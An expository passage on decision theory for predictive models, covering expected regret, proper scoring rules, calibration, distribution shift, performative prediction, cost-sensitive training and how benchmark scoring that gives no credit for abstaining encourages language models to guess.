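Suppose the probability of a fault is 0.25, but the alarm's model estimates it as 0.15. The threshold is 0.2, so the alarm stays silent, with an expected loss of 4 × 0.25 = 1.00. Sounding it would have had an expected loss of 0.75, so the error adds 0.25 to the expected loss. An estimate of 0.21 or even 0.90 would have added nothing, because the alarm would have sounded.

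If the true probability is $p$, the wrong act costs $|4p-(1-p)| = 5\,|p-0.2|$ more than the right one. The estimate varies with the training sample, so to judge the procedure we need the average cost over the samples that might have turned up:

$$\text{expected regret} = 5\,|p-0.2| \times P(\text{the estimate leads to the wrong act})$$

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, derive expected regret as the same kind of product for a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. As $p$ moves away from the threshold, mistakes become rarer but more harmful, so expected regret is highest at an intermediate distance.

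Suppose an engineer tests ten machines of a new type and uses the share that are faulty as the estimate of $p$. If exactly two are faulty, the estimate is 0.2, and as-if optimisation, which takes the estimate at face value, is indifferent between staying silent and sounding the alarm. But the engineer's rule for that case affects the highest expected regret across all values of $p$. If the rule is to stay silent, the highest expected regret is about 0.20, which occurs when a third of all such machines are faulty. If the rule is to sound the alarm, it is about 0.14.

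### Judging a rule outside its model

Manski distinguishes the *state space*, which contains every state the decision maker considers possible, from the *model space*, which contains only the states the model allows. Econometricians often defend as-if optimisation by proving that the estimate approaches the truth as the sample grows, provided the model is correct. Manski argues that they should evaluate the resulting decisions over the whole state space, including states in which the model is wrong. By this standard, the same model may be good enough for one decision and dangerous for another.

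Missing data provide a simple example. Suppose a fifth of the factory's inspection records are missing, and 15% of the machines in the remaining records are faulty. A common model treats the machines with missing records as similar to the others, which gives an overall share of 15%, so the alarm stays silent. But if nobody knows anything about those machines, the overall share could be anywhere from 12% (if none of them are faulty) to 32% (if they all are). Staying silent would add 0.6 to the expected loss if the share is 32%, while sounding the alarm would add 0.4 if it is 12%, so sounding the alarm keeps the largest possible regret smaller. Collecting more records wouldn't narrow the range if a fifth of them were still missing.

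As-if optimisation can do well when the data are good. If a trial randomly assigns patients to two treatments, an as-if optimiser picks the treatment with the higher observed success rate. Manski reports that with 145 patients per treatment, the maximum expected regret of this rule is one percentage point of success rate. A conventional significance test has a maximum of five points, because it limits the probability of one kind of error regardless of how large a loss each error causes.

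### Proper scoring rules

If a system's decisions depend on its probabilities, its developers should train and test it in a way that rewards accurate probabilities. A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if forecasters cannot lower their expected penalty by reporting a probability other than the one they believe.

The *Brier score* is $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

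$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. The log loss is also proper. The absolute error $|q-y|$ is not, because its expected value is $p+q(1-2p)$, so a forecaster who thinks the probability of a fault is 0.3 does best to report 0. An alarm that relied on such reports would stay silent when it ought to sound.

The Brier score also has a meaning in terms of decisions. Take a decision with threshold $t$, and scale the losses so that a false alarm costs $t$ and a miss costs $1-t$. If the fault occurs, a forecast of $q$ leads to a miss for every threshold above $q$. If it doesn't occur, the forecast leads to a false alarm for every threshold below $q$. The average losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1 are

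$$\int_q^1(1-t)\,dt=\frac{(1-q)^2}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^q t\,dt=\frac{q^2}{2}$$

Both are half the Brier score. The score therefore suits a forecaster whose users have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a model's performance at a threshold of 0.8 is irrelevant to a factory with a threshold of 0.2. In their critique of accuracy as a measure, Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score and log loss, and propose a clipped Brier score that covers only a plausible range of thresholds.

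Clipping can change which model scores better. Suppose half the machines have a fault probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.9. Model A's forecasts are 0.15 and 0.9, and model B's are 0.25 and 0.7. A has the better Brier score because its one error is smaller. But at a threshold of 0.2, A's forecasts wrongly leave the alarm off for half the machines, while B's lead to the right decision for all of them. B has the better score when the Brier score is clipped to thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3.

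### Calibration

Forecasts are *calibrated* if the event happens in a share $q$ of the cases with forecast $q$, for every value of $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid q\,]=q$$

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) identifies two benefits of calibrated forecasts for someone who decides from the forecasts alone. Whatever the losses are, the decision maker does best by treating the forecasts as true probabilities. The decision maker can also calculate the average loss before seeing the outcomes, which helps a hospital that may wait years for them or never learn them.

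Calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. If 10% of machines are faulty, a model that gives every machine a probability of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, but the alarm never sounds and the average loss is 0.40. The sensor from Wald's setting gives a positive signal for 80% of faulty machines and 30% of safe ones. With this sensor, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of about 0.23 after a positive signal and 0.03 after a negative one. These forecasts are also calibrated, but they reduce the average loss to 0.35 because they separate some of the faulty machines from the safe ones.

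The Brier score reflects both qualities. If $r$ is the actual frequency of the event among cases with forecast $q$, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-r)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[r(1-r)\big]$$

The left-hand term measures miscalibration and is zero for both models. The right-hand term is 0.090 for the constant forecast and 0.081 for the forecasts that use the sensor.

Calibration is also a property of groups. Patients given a calibrated forecast of 0.2 may include some whose risk is 0.05 and others whose risk is 0.35. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn hospitals against presenting calibration guarantees as promises to individual patients.

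### Measuring calibration by the decisions it supports

The usual measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error*, the average absolute gap between forecasts and actual frequencies. It can jump after a tiny change in the forecasts. If half of all cases are positive and a model gives every case a probability of 0.5, the error is 0. If the model instead gives the positive cases 0.501 and the negative ones 0.499, the error rises to almost 0.5, even though the forecasts are now far more informative.

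The measure also gives equal gaps the same weight, whatever their consequences. For the alarm, the gap between 0.15 and 0.25 leads to the wrong act, but the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 does not change the act.

Zhao and colleagues therefore defined *decision calibration*. For a chosen set of loss functions, and the decision rules that are optimal for them, the loss that the forecasts predict must equal the real loss on average:

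$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\big]$$

Here $\hat p(X)$ is the forecast for a case $X$, $\delta$ is the decision rule, $Y$ is the real outcome, and $\hat Y$ is an outcome simulated from the forecast. If the set contains every possible loss function, this condition is the same as full calibration.

The weaker requirement is most helpful when there are many possible outcomes. A model of seven skin conditions gives seven probabilities for each image. Full calibration has to hold for every combination of these probabilities, and the data needed to check it tend to grow exponentially with the number of conditions. But a hospital that only chooses whether to treat needs the forecasts to be right on average among the patients it treats and among those it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm looks for the division of cases by decision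 where forecasts and outcomes differ most, shifts the forecasts to close the gap, and repeats.

In tests on skin images with 500 randomly generated loss functions and three possible acts, decision calibration brought predicted losses closer to real ones but reduced the real losses only slightly. It helped less on ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. The main practical gain was a more accurate estimate of how much loss to expect. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) later showed that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two acts, although it needs only a modest amount of data.

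Even with only two possible outcomes, full calibration is hard to measure from a finite sample. One approach uses the *swap regret*, which is how much a decision maker could gain by consistently replacing one act with another, such as staying silent wherever the forecasts led to an alarm. Forecasts are calibrated exactly when the swap regret is zero for every decision problem, so its largest value over all problems with utilities from 0 to 1 is a natural measure of miscalibration.

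This measure doesn't work on samples. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and the forecasts are exactly right. No two cases in a sample have the same forecast, so with hindsight one can assign each forecast the outcome that followed it. The measured regret is then at least 1/9, however large the sample.

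In their solution, the decision maker rounds the forecasts before using them, so that each rounded value covers many cases. They choose how finely to round so that the rounding error roughly matches the measured miscalibration. If the resulting measure is $\alpha$, a decision maker who rounds this way has a swap regret of at most $4\alpha$. For the alarm, whose losses run from 0 to 4, a measure of 0.01 guarantees a regret of at most 0.16 per machine, which is a weak guarantee because the sensor itself saves only 0.05.

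For calibrated forecasts, the new measure's sampling error with $T$ cases shrinks at a rate of $T^{-1/2}\log T$, compared with $T^{-1/3}$ for the best earlier measures that give the same protection. If we ignore the unknown constants, the new rate is better only above about 20 million cases. For ordinary datasets, the stronger evidence comes from experiments by Bairaktari and colleagues, in which the new measure varied least from sample to sample in most settings.

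### When the population changes

A model calibrated on one population can be badly wrong on another. Suppose 10% of machines at the original factory are faulty and the model gives a certain machine a 0.25 probability of being faulty. At a new site only 2% are faulty, but faulty and safe machines each produce the same range of readings as before.

We can correct the forecast by using odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. Bayes' theorem says that the odds after a reading are the odds before it multiplied by a factor that measures the strength of the evidence. At the original factory, the odds were 1/9 before the reading and 1/3 after it, so the factor was 3. At the new site,

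$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times 3=\frac{3}{49}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{3}{52}\approx 0.058$$

The right decision changes from sounding the alarm to staying silent, which now has an expected loss of 0.23, compared with 0.94 for sounding the alarm. The operator could also keep the old forecasts and raise the threshold to about 0.58. An old forecast at that level means the evidence multiplies the odds by 12.25, which is enough to reach a probability of 0.2 at the new site.

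The correction depends on why faults became rarer. Suppose instead that old machines develop more faults, the model uses each machine's age, and the new site has fewer old machines. The fault rate among machines of a given age hasn't changed, so a forecast of 0.25 is still right and the alarm should sound. The overall rate of 2% is therefore not enough to decide whether to sound the alarm. The model's average forecast at the new site can help distinguish the two cases. It should fall to about 2% if only the mix of ages has changed, but it will usually stay higher if the same readings now go with a different fault rate.

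*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how well different kinds of model transfer between groups of people. The models predicted the certain sum of money that people would consider as good as a given lottery. Two general-purpose algorithms, random forests and kernel regression, predicted better than economic models when the training and test data came from the same group. When the models were trained on one group and tested on another, the economic models were more reliable, and the algorithms' errors could be substantially larger.

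The flexible algorithms had trouble extending their predictions to unfamiliar lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups of people that had faced the same lotteries, the algorithms and the economic models transferred almost equally well, so the algorithms' weakness wasn't that they had learned the quirks of one group. When the lotteries were completely different, the economic models' advantage grew. This is one application with two fairly simple algorithms, so it provides little evidence about large neural networks, but it shows that a test on familiar inputs can favour the model that will do worse on new ones.

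### Testing over possible populations

Machine-learning researchers usually test models by *cross-validation*. They split the data into, say, five parts, train a model on four and measure its loss on the fifth, then repeat until each part has served as the test. In the April 2025 version of their paper, Dominitz and Manski argue for replacing this practice with an evaluation based on Wald's theory. Their evaluation covers all the training samples that might have been drawn, all the populations that might have produced them, and all the populations in which someone might use the model.

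To see what difference this makes, compare two rules for the alarm with the poor sensor, whose average losses depend on how common faults are:

| Rule | 2% faulty | 10% faulty | 20% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sound the alarm | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Follow the signal | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Given enough records from a site where 10% of machines are faulty, cross-validation would favour following the signal. But if the company may use the alarm anywhere with a fault rate between 2% and 10%, following the signal could give an expected loss up to 0.23 higher than the better rule, while never sounding the alarm could give one at most 0.05 higher. Under minimax regret, the criterion Dominitz and Manski prefer, the company would therefore never sound the alarm. If rates of up to 20% are possible, never sounding it could give an expected loss 0.40 higher, and the company would follow the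 signal instead. To use this method, the company must state which populations it considers possible, and the chosen rule can depend heavily on which ones it includes.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, propose a less demanding approach for medicine. They adapt the log loss to average a model's cost-weighted performance over a clinically relevant range of disease rates. This deals with changes in how common a disease is, but not with every way two hospitals can differ.

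The full method needs a lot of computing. For each state on a grid, a program must simulate many training samples, train the model on each, and record how often the model leads to the wrong act. It multiplies that frequency by the loss from the error, then finds the state where the product is largest. Trygve Haavelmo, an economist who recommended Wald's theory for prediction in 1944, gave up on applying it because the mathematics was too laborious. Dominitz and Manski admit that the full method is still impractical for models like one that estimated the risk of a blocked artery from over 16,000 patient characteristics, using data on almost 250,000 emergency visits.

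Dominitz and Manski also claim that cross-validation and prediction contests "cannot yield generalizable lessons", which is too strong. If an engineer tests a finished model on 10,000 new cases drawn independently from the population where it will be used, the measured error rate has at least a 95% chance of being within 1.4 percentage points of the true one, which is a general lesson about the model in that population. A reviewer objected that machine learning had produced remarkable breakthroughs without this kind of theory, and Dominitz and Manski credited more data, faster computers and new methods. But researchers also needed a way to tell which new methods were better, and they could do that by testing on held-out data. The criticism is much stronger when a hospital relies on such a test to adopt a model trained somewhere else.

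### Predictions that change the outcome

So far we have assumed that neither the prediction nor the resulting act affects the state. Dominitz and Manski make this assumption explicit in their medical example, where treatment changes how severe an illness is but not whether the patient has it. In other cases, the act changes the event that the model was supposed to predict.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose the bank lends $100 for a year at either 10% or 20%, and loses the full $100 if the borrower defaults. Its model puts the probability of default at 5%, based on past loans at the lower rate. At that probability, the expected profit is $4.50 at the lower rate and $14 at the higher one. If the higher rate actually raises the probability of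 default to 15%, the expected profit from charging it is $2, less than at the lower rate.

The mistake was to use one probability for both acts. The formula must instead use $p_a(s)$, the probability that state $s$ will occur if the bank chooses act $a$:

$$EU(a)=\sum_s p_a(s)\,u(a,s)$$

To estimate the missing number, the bank needs evidence about what happens when it charges the higher rate, either from an experiment or from a justified causal assumption. More records at the lower rate can't provide that evidence.

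The same problem affects training. Perdomo and colleagues write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and define the model's *performative risk* as its average loss on that distribution:

$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

Here each new model changes the data distribution, so a developer who retrains on the latest data may have to do so repeatedly. In ordinary test risk, the distribution is the same whichever model the developer chooses.

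Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. A visible feature $x$ is either 1 or −1, the forecast is $\frac12+\theta x$, and the actual chance is $\frac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x$. Let $\mu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. If the initial forecast is 50%, coins with $x=1$ land heads 60% of the time. Retraining raises the forecast to 60%, which raises the chance to 62.5%, and further retraining brings both to about 63.3%. The resulting model is *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that, in general, retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the data don't react too strongly to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to any algorithm that learns from a stream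 of data and whose average regret shrinks to zero.

The stable model does not minimize performative risk. Under squared error, the best forecast for $x=1$ is 0.70, although only 65% of those coins then land heads. Its average loss is 0.230, compared with 0.232 for the stable forecast, because it moves the chance of heads further from one half, which makes the coin easier to predict. If heads stands for a loan default, this forecast reduces the loss by causing more defaults among risky borrowers. The training objective measures predictability, which may have nothing to do with what the bank or its customers want.

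Stability is also easier to check than optimality, because checking it requires only the data that the model produces, while showing that a model is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would produce (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

Sometimes people want a prediction to fail. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. If the help works, these pupils graduate, and the model looks less accurate than it would have if the schools had done nothing.

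Accurate predictions can lead to harmful decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients most likely to survive, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

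Suppose the two groups are equally large, and that with treatment, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. If the model's policy withholds treatment from only the fast-growing group, survival in that group falls to 20%, and overall survival drops from 50% to 40%. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the policy has widened the gap in survival between the groups. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

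Monitoring calibration would reveal a change, since the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. It wouldn't show whether the change was good or bad, because successful treatment of high-risk patients also makes forecasts wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after the hospital adopts it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect on the outcome. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions is too strong, because sparing patients the side effects of a treatment that doesn't prolong their lives is a benefit, even though a survival forecast doesn't measure it.

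They recommend models that predict what will happen under each treatment, which would supply the separate probabilities used in the formula. To find out whether a model helps patients, they favour a trial that gives it to some clinicians at random and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients.

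## Error costs chosen by designers

The expected utility rule needs a loss for each kind of error. Records of past faults don't measure how bad it is to miss a fault, so someone has to choose that loss. A developer who ignores losses and optimizes a system for accuracy has still chosen them, because accuracy counts a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad.

### Accuracy and its rivals

One way to score a classifier is to take each combination of decision and true class, multiply the share of cases in it by the utility of that result, and add up the products:

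$$\sum_{i,j} U_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which the classifier chooses $i$ and the truth is $j$, and $U_{ij}$ is the utility of that combination. Accuracy is this sum with a utility of 1 for every correct decision and 0 for every error. Dyrland and colleagues argue that every sound measure must have this form, with utilities that come from the problem and don't depend on the classifier.

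Several popular measures of classifier performance can disagree with expected utility. One is *precision*, the share of alarms that are justified. Suppose a factory's fault detector raises ten alarms, all justified, and an engineer makes it more sensitive, so that it raises 100 more, half of them justified. If each missed fault causes a loss of 4 units and each false alarm a loss of 1, the change prevents 200 units of loss and causes 50, but precision falls from 100% to 55%. Each false alarm adds the same loss, but its effect on precision depends on how many alarms the detector has already raised. Dyrland and colleagues show that no set of utilities makes precision rank every pair of classifiers correctly. They reach the same conclusion about the AUC and the F1 measure, which combines precision with the share of faults caught.

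Knowing which error is worse isn't enough to choose a measure. In Dyrland and colleagues' factory example, mistakes about short-lived components are more expensive, so a manager might judge classifiers by the share of short-lived components they identify. That measure favours classifier A, which does earn more under the first set of gains. Under a second set, short-lived components still matter more, but B earns 7.3 currency units per component and A earns 4.7.

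### Where costs can enter

Designers who know the costs can apply them to the training data, to the training loss or to the final decision. Take the factory's records of 200 faulty and 800 safe machines, and suppose that the learning algorithm produces classifiers that sound the alarm above a probability of 0.5, when the losses call for a threshold of 0.2. Elkan proved how to correct for this by changing the training data. To get a threshold of $p^*$ from an algorithm that uses $p_0$, one multiplies the number of negative cases, here the safe machines, by

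$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\cdot\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

For the alarm this is 1/4, so the designer keeps a random 200 of the 800 safe machines. The fault probabilities then change as follows:

| Signal | All records (threshold 0.2) | A quarter of the safe machines (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 160/400 = 0.40 | 160/220 = 0.73 |
| Negative | 40/600 = 0.07 | 40/180 = 0.22 |

Either way, the alarm should sound after a positive signal and stay silent after a negative one.

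Throwing away 600 records is wasteful, so the designer might instead multiply the training loss on every faulty machine by 4. This has the same effect on the predicted probabilities, which no longer match real frequencies. Someone who wants the true probability must divide the predicted odds by 4, which turns a probability of 0.73 back into 0.40.

Engineers often balance the classes in their training data simply because one of them is rare, but in doing so they also choose how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. After balancing, a threshold of 0.5 makes the alarm sound whenever a machine's fault probability is above the fault rate in the original data. When 20% of machines are faulty, this happens to suit a loss of 4 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. When 2% are faulty, it makes a miss count 49 times as much as a false alarm.

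Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the final decision. He argued that changing the mix of classes had little effect on what the standard methods of 2001 learned. Bayesian classifiers model the readings of faulty and safe machines separately, so a different mix changes only their estimate of how common faults are. Decision trees sort cases through a series of tests, which stay much the same whatever the mix. The exception is pruning, which removes branches that don't seem to help. If faults are rare, pruning can reduce the whole tree to the single answer "safe", which is useless when missing a fault is expensive.

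Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found that on one of his datasets, resampling the data, adjusting the costs and moving the threshold all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases a classifier catches against its rate of false alarms. Changing the costs moved the classifier along this curve without making a better trade-off available. If this holds generally, setting the threshold is the most convenient way to account for costs, because a designer can change it without retraining the model.

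### Training on the costs

Engineers who put error costs into training often expect a model to learn better if its training loss reflects what matters to its users. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation in *Misaligned by Design* on two kinds of image classifier. One learned to identify diseases from 91,324 chest X-rays, and the other learned to name the objects in small photographs from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

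In each main experiment, Autor and colleagues chose one class, such as pneumonia, and gave it 99 times the weight of any other. They trained some networks on a log loss with these weights. They trained others on the ordinary log loss and adjusted the probabilities afterwards by the formula

$$p_y=\frac{w_y\,q_y}{\sum_k w_k\,q_k}$$

where $q_y$ is the network's probability for class $y$ and $w_y$ is the weight of that class. A probability of 0.02 for pneumonia becomes 1.98/(1.98 + 0.98), or about 0.67. They trained five networks of each kind for each class, then measured the weighted loss of both kinds on test images.

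| Emphasised class | Share of training images | Weighted training | Adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |
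| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |

For every class, the networks trained on the weighted loss did worse on that loss, on average, than the adjusted networks. For every class except infiltration, the best network trained on the weighted loss did worse than the worst adjusted network.

The final decisions improved less than these percentages suggest. The measure of how useful the classifications were increased only from 0.988 to 0.989 for cats. It increased from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and didn't change for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

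Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing *choosing* from *learning*. For choosing, the weights correctly push the network towards reporting pneumonia even when it is fairly unlikely. But the network learns less about how to tell patients apart, because once its output is close to 1 for most of them, doing so hardly reduces the loss.

In a simplified case with two classes, a network might give every patient a pneumonia probability of 0.5 when it could learn to separate them into two equal groups with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Learning this separation would reduce the ordinary log loss by 12%. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia, it would reduce the weighted loss by only 6%, assuming the network's outputs before and after are the best possible for that loss.

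This explanation works less well for rare diseases. If the average probability is 0.003, separating patients at 0.001 from patients at 0.005 would reduce the ordinary loss by 3.6% and the weighted loss by 8.2%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the pressure to learn at extreme probabilities, but pneumonia, their leading example, is in that range. The explanation could still hold if the weights stop the network from learning to distinguish the other diseases and learning to do so also helps it recognise pneumonia.

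A statistical explanation is that the weights make training depend on too few images. Only about 200 of the training X-rays were labelled pneumonia, yet with a weight of 99 they account for almost a quarter of the total weight, so their quirks have a large influence. This resembles the textbook result that unweighted estimates of linear models are more precise when the errors are equally variable in all cases. Autor and colleagues object that unweighted training should then perform better even without the adjustment, which it doesn't. The objection is weak, because even a perfect estimate of the ordinary probability is the wrong output for a loss that multiplies errors on one class by 99.

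The rarest X-ray class gained the most and the most common gained the least, which fits the statistical explanation. The large gain for cats, which made up a tenth of their collection, fits it less well. The experiments' evidence that weighted training did worse is therefore stronger than their evidence about why.

The results also cover only a few image tasks, mostly at an extreme cost ratio of 99 to 1. Some of the same researchers had earlier studied pneumonia with only two classes and found effects in the same direction, but too small to matter much. Even so, the results support Elkan's advice for networks far larger than any he considered. At a 99-to-1 ratio, the threshold is a probability of 1%, so the advice depends on the network's ability to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk.

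### When the costs are wrong

All these methods assume that the designer knows the costs. Bianca Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) pointed out in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* that costs, like probabilities, may have to be estimated. Bontempi calculated the harm that errors in either estimate would cause.

Let $p$ be the probability of a fault, $m$ the cost of a miss and $f$ the cost of a false alarm. The difference in expected loss between sounding the alarm and staying silent is

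$$\delta=f(1-p)-m\,p$$

The designer has only an estimate of $\delta$. If the estimate has the wrong sign, the system chooses the wrong act and the expected loss rises by $|\delta|$. Bontempi assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution around the true value with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average increase in loss is then

$$\Delta=|\delta|\;\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\delta|}{\sigma}\right)$$

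where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This is the same kind of product as the expected regret from badly estimated probabilities.

Bontempi applied the formula with costs of 0.5 for a miss and 0.3 for a false alarm, and with fault probabilities from 0.05 to 0.5. He found that errors in the costs could do more harm than equally large errors in the probability. When one state was rare, errors in the costs could raise the expected loss to about three times its lowest possible value.

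The comparison relies on a mistaken formula for $\sigma$. The probability estimate appears in both terms of $\delta$, so an estimate that is too high understates the expected loss from an alarm and overstates the expected loss from silence. Bontempi treats these two effects as independent. If $s$ is the standard error of the probability, his formula adds $(0.3^2+0.5^2)s^2=0.34s^2$ to the variance, but the correct figure is $(0.3+0.5)^2s^2=0.64s^2$.

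If both costs also have a standard error of $s$, their errors contribute $[(1-p)^2+p^2]\,s^2$, which is at least $0.5s^2$. Errors in the costs are therefore worse at every fault probability under Bontempi's formula, but under the correct formula they are worse only when the rarer state has a probability below about 0.24.

Tripling the average loss also requires very large errors in the estimated costs. At a fault probability of 0.05, the lowest possible average loss is 0.025, and choosing the wrong act adds 0.26. The loss triples when the estimates of both costs have a standard error of about 0.31, which is larger than the cost of a false alarm. Normally distributed estimates with that much error would often be negative. If the estimates are instead spread evenly between zero and twice the true costs, the system chooses the wrong act about 4% of the time and the average loss rises by 46%.

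Errors in a cost and errors in a probability have no natural common scale. Restating costs of $0.30 and $0.50 as 30 and 50 cents would leave every decision the same, but a standard error of 0.1 in each cost would then mean a tenth of a cent, and errors in the probability would look far more harmful by comparison. In Bontempi's simulations, which don't use the mistaken formula, errors in the costs also did more harm than errors in the probabilities, but Bontempi too gives both the same standard errors. Bontempi measures harm relative to the lowest possible loss, which gives extra weight to cases where one state is very rare.

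Bontempi's broader argument, that researchers have neglected costs, doesn't depend on this comparison. Suppose the true loss from a miss is 4 but the designer enters 2, which raises the threshold from 0.2 to 1/3. For a machine with a fault probability of 0.3, the system then gives no warning, and the expected loss is 1.2 instead of the 0.7 it would be with a warning. A better model would not help, because the probability is already right. More records usually make a probability estimate more precise, but they don't correct a mistaken cost.

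Rough costs are better than none. Dyrland and colleagues found that utilities with errors as large as 20% of the highest utility ranked more pairs of classifiers correctly than any of the popular measures they tested, such as precision and F1. A designer who is unsure about the costs can average the possible values. If a miss is equally likely to have a loss of 2 or 6, and those odds don't depend on the chance of a fault, the expected utility rule uses 4.

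### Tests that reward guessing

Benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare language models, also assign costs to errors. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a model that replies "I don't know" scores the same as one that answers incorrectly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit.

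Under this scoring, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why language models still state falsehoods with confidence, since developers choose and refine models partly by their benchmark scores. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, the expected score for answering is

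$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

Abstaining scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only if $q$ is above $t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper mistakenly gives 2) and 9 points for 0.9. The threshold formula is the same as the alarm's, with the penalty replacing the loss from a false alarm and the lost point replacing the loss from a miss.

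In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With OpenAI's GPT-5, this reduced the share of wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and the share of correct ones from 49% to 42%. The method therefore made the model worse when judged by accuracy, but it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a penalty of 1 point. The other three models showed the same pattern.

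When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in the question, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, though not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the error-reducing method, so they would have done better to abstain every time. With the scoring stated, the method improved every model's score even when there was no penalty. That result is little evidence about abstaining, because for that test Kalai and colleagues changed the method so that the model picked the better of two answers and never abstained.

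Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Their proposal also gives every wrong answer to a question the same penalty, even though overstating an elevator's capacity is more dangerous than understating it. They chose simple scoring because the severity of an error is hard to assess and people would disagree about it. A stated threshold at least makes the benchmark's penalty for errors explicit, and testing at several thresholds avoids depending on just one.

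Training a model to follow a stated threshold has proved difficult. An earlier team put the threshold in the prompt and used the matching penalty as a negative reward, but their model made about the same number of errors at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the training algorithm, which generates several answers to the same question, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation.

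Suppose half of the answers in a set are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the algorithm leaves them unchanged. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, and the algorithm turns them into 1 and −1 as well. The size of the penalty has an effect only when a set contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which was rare.

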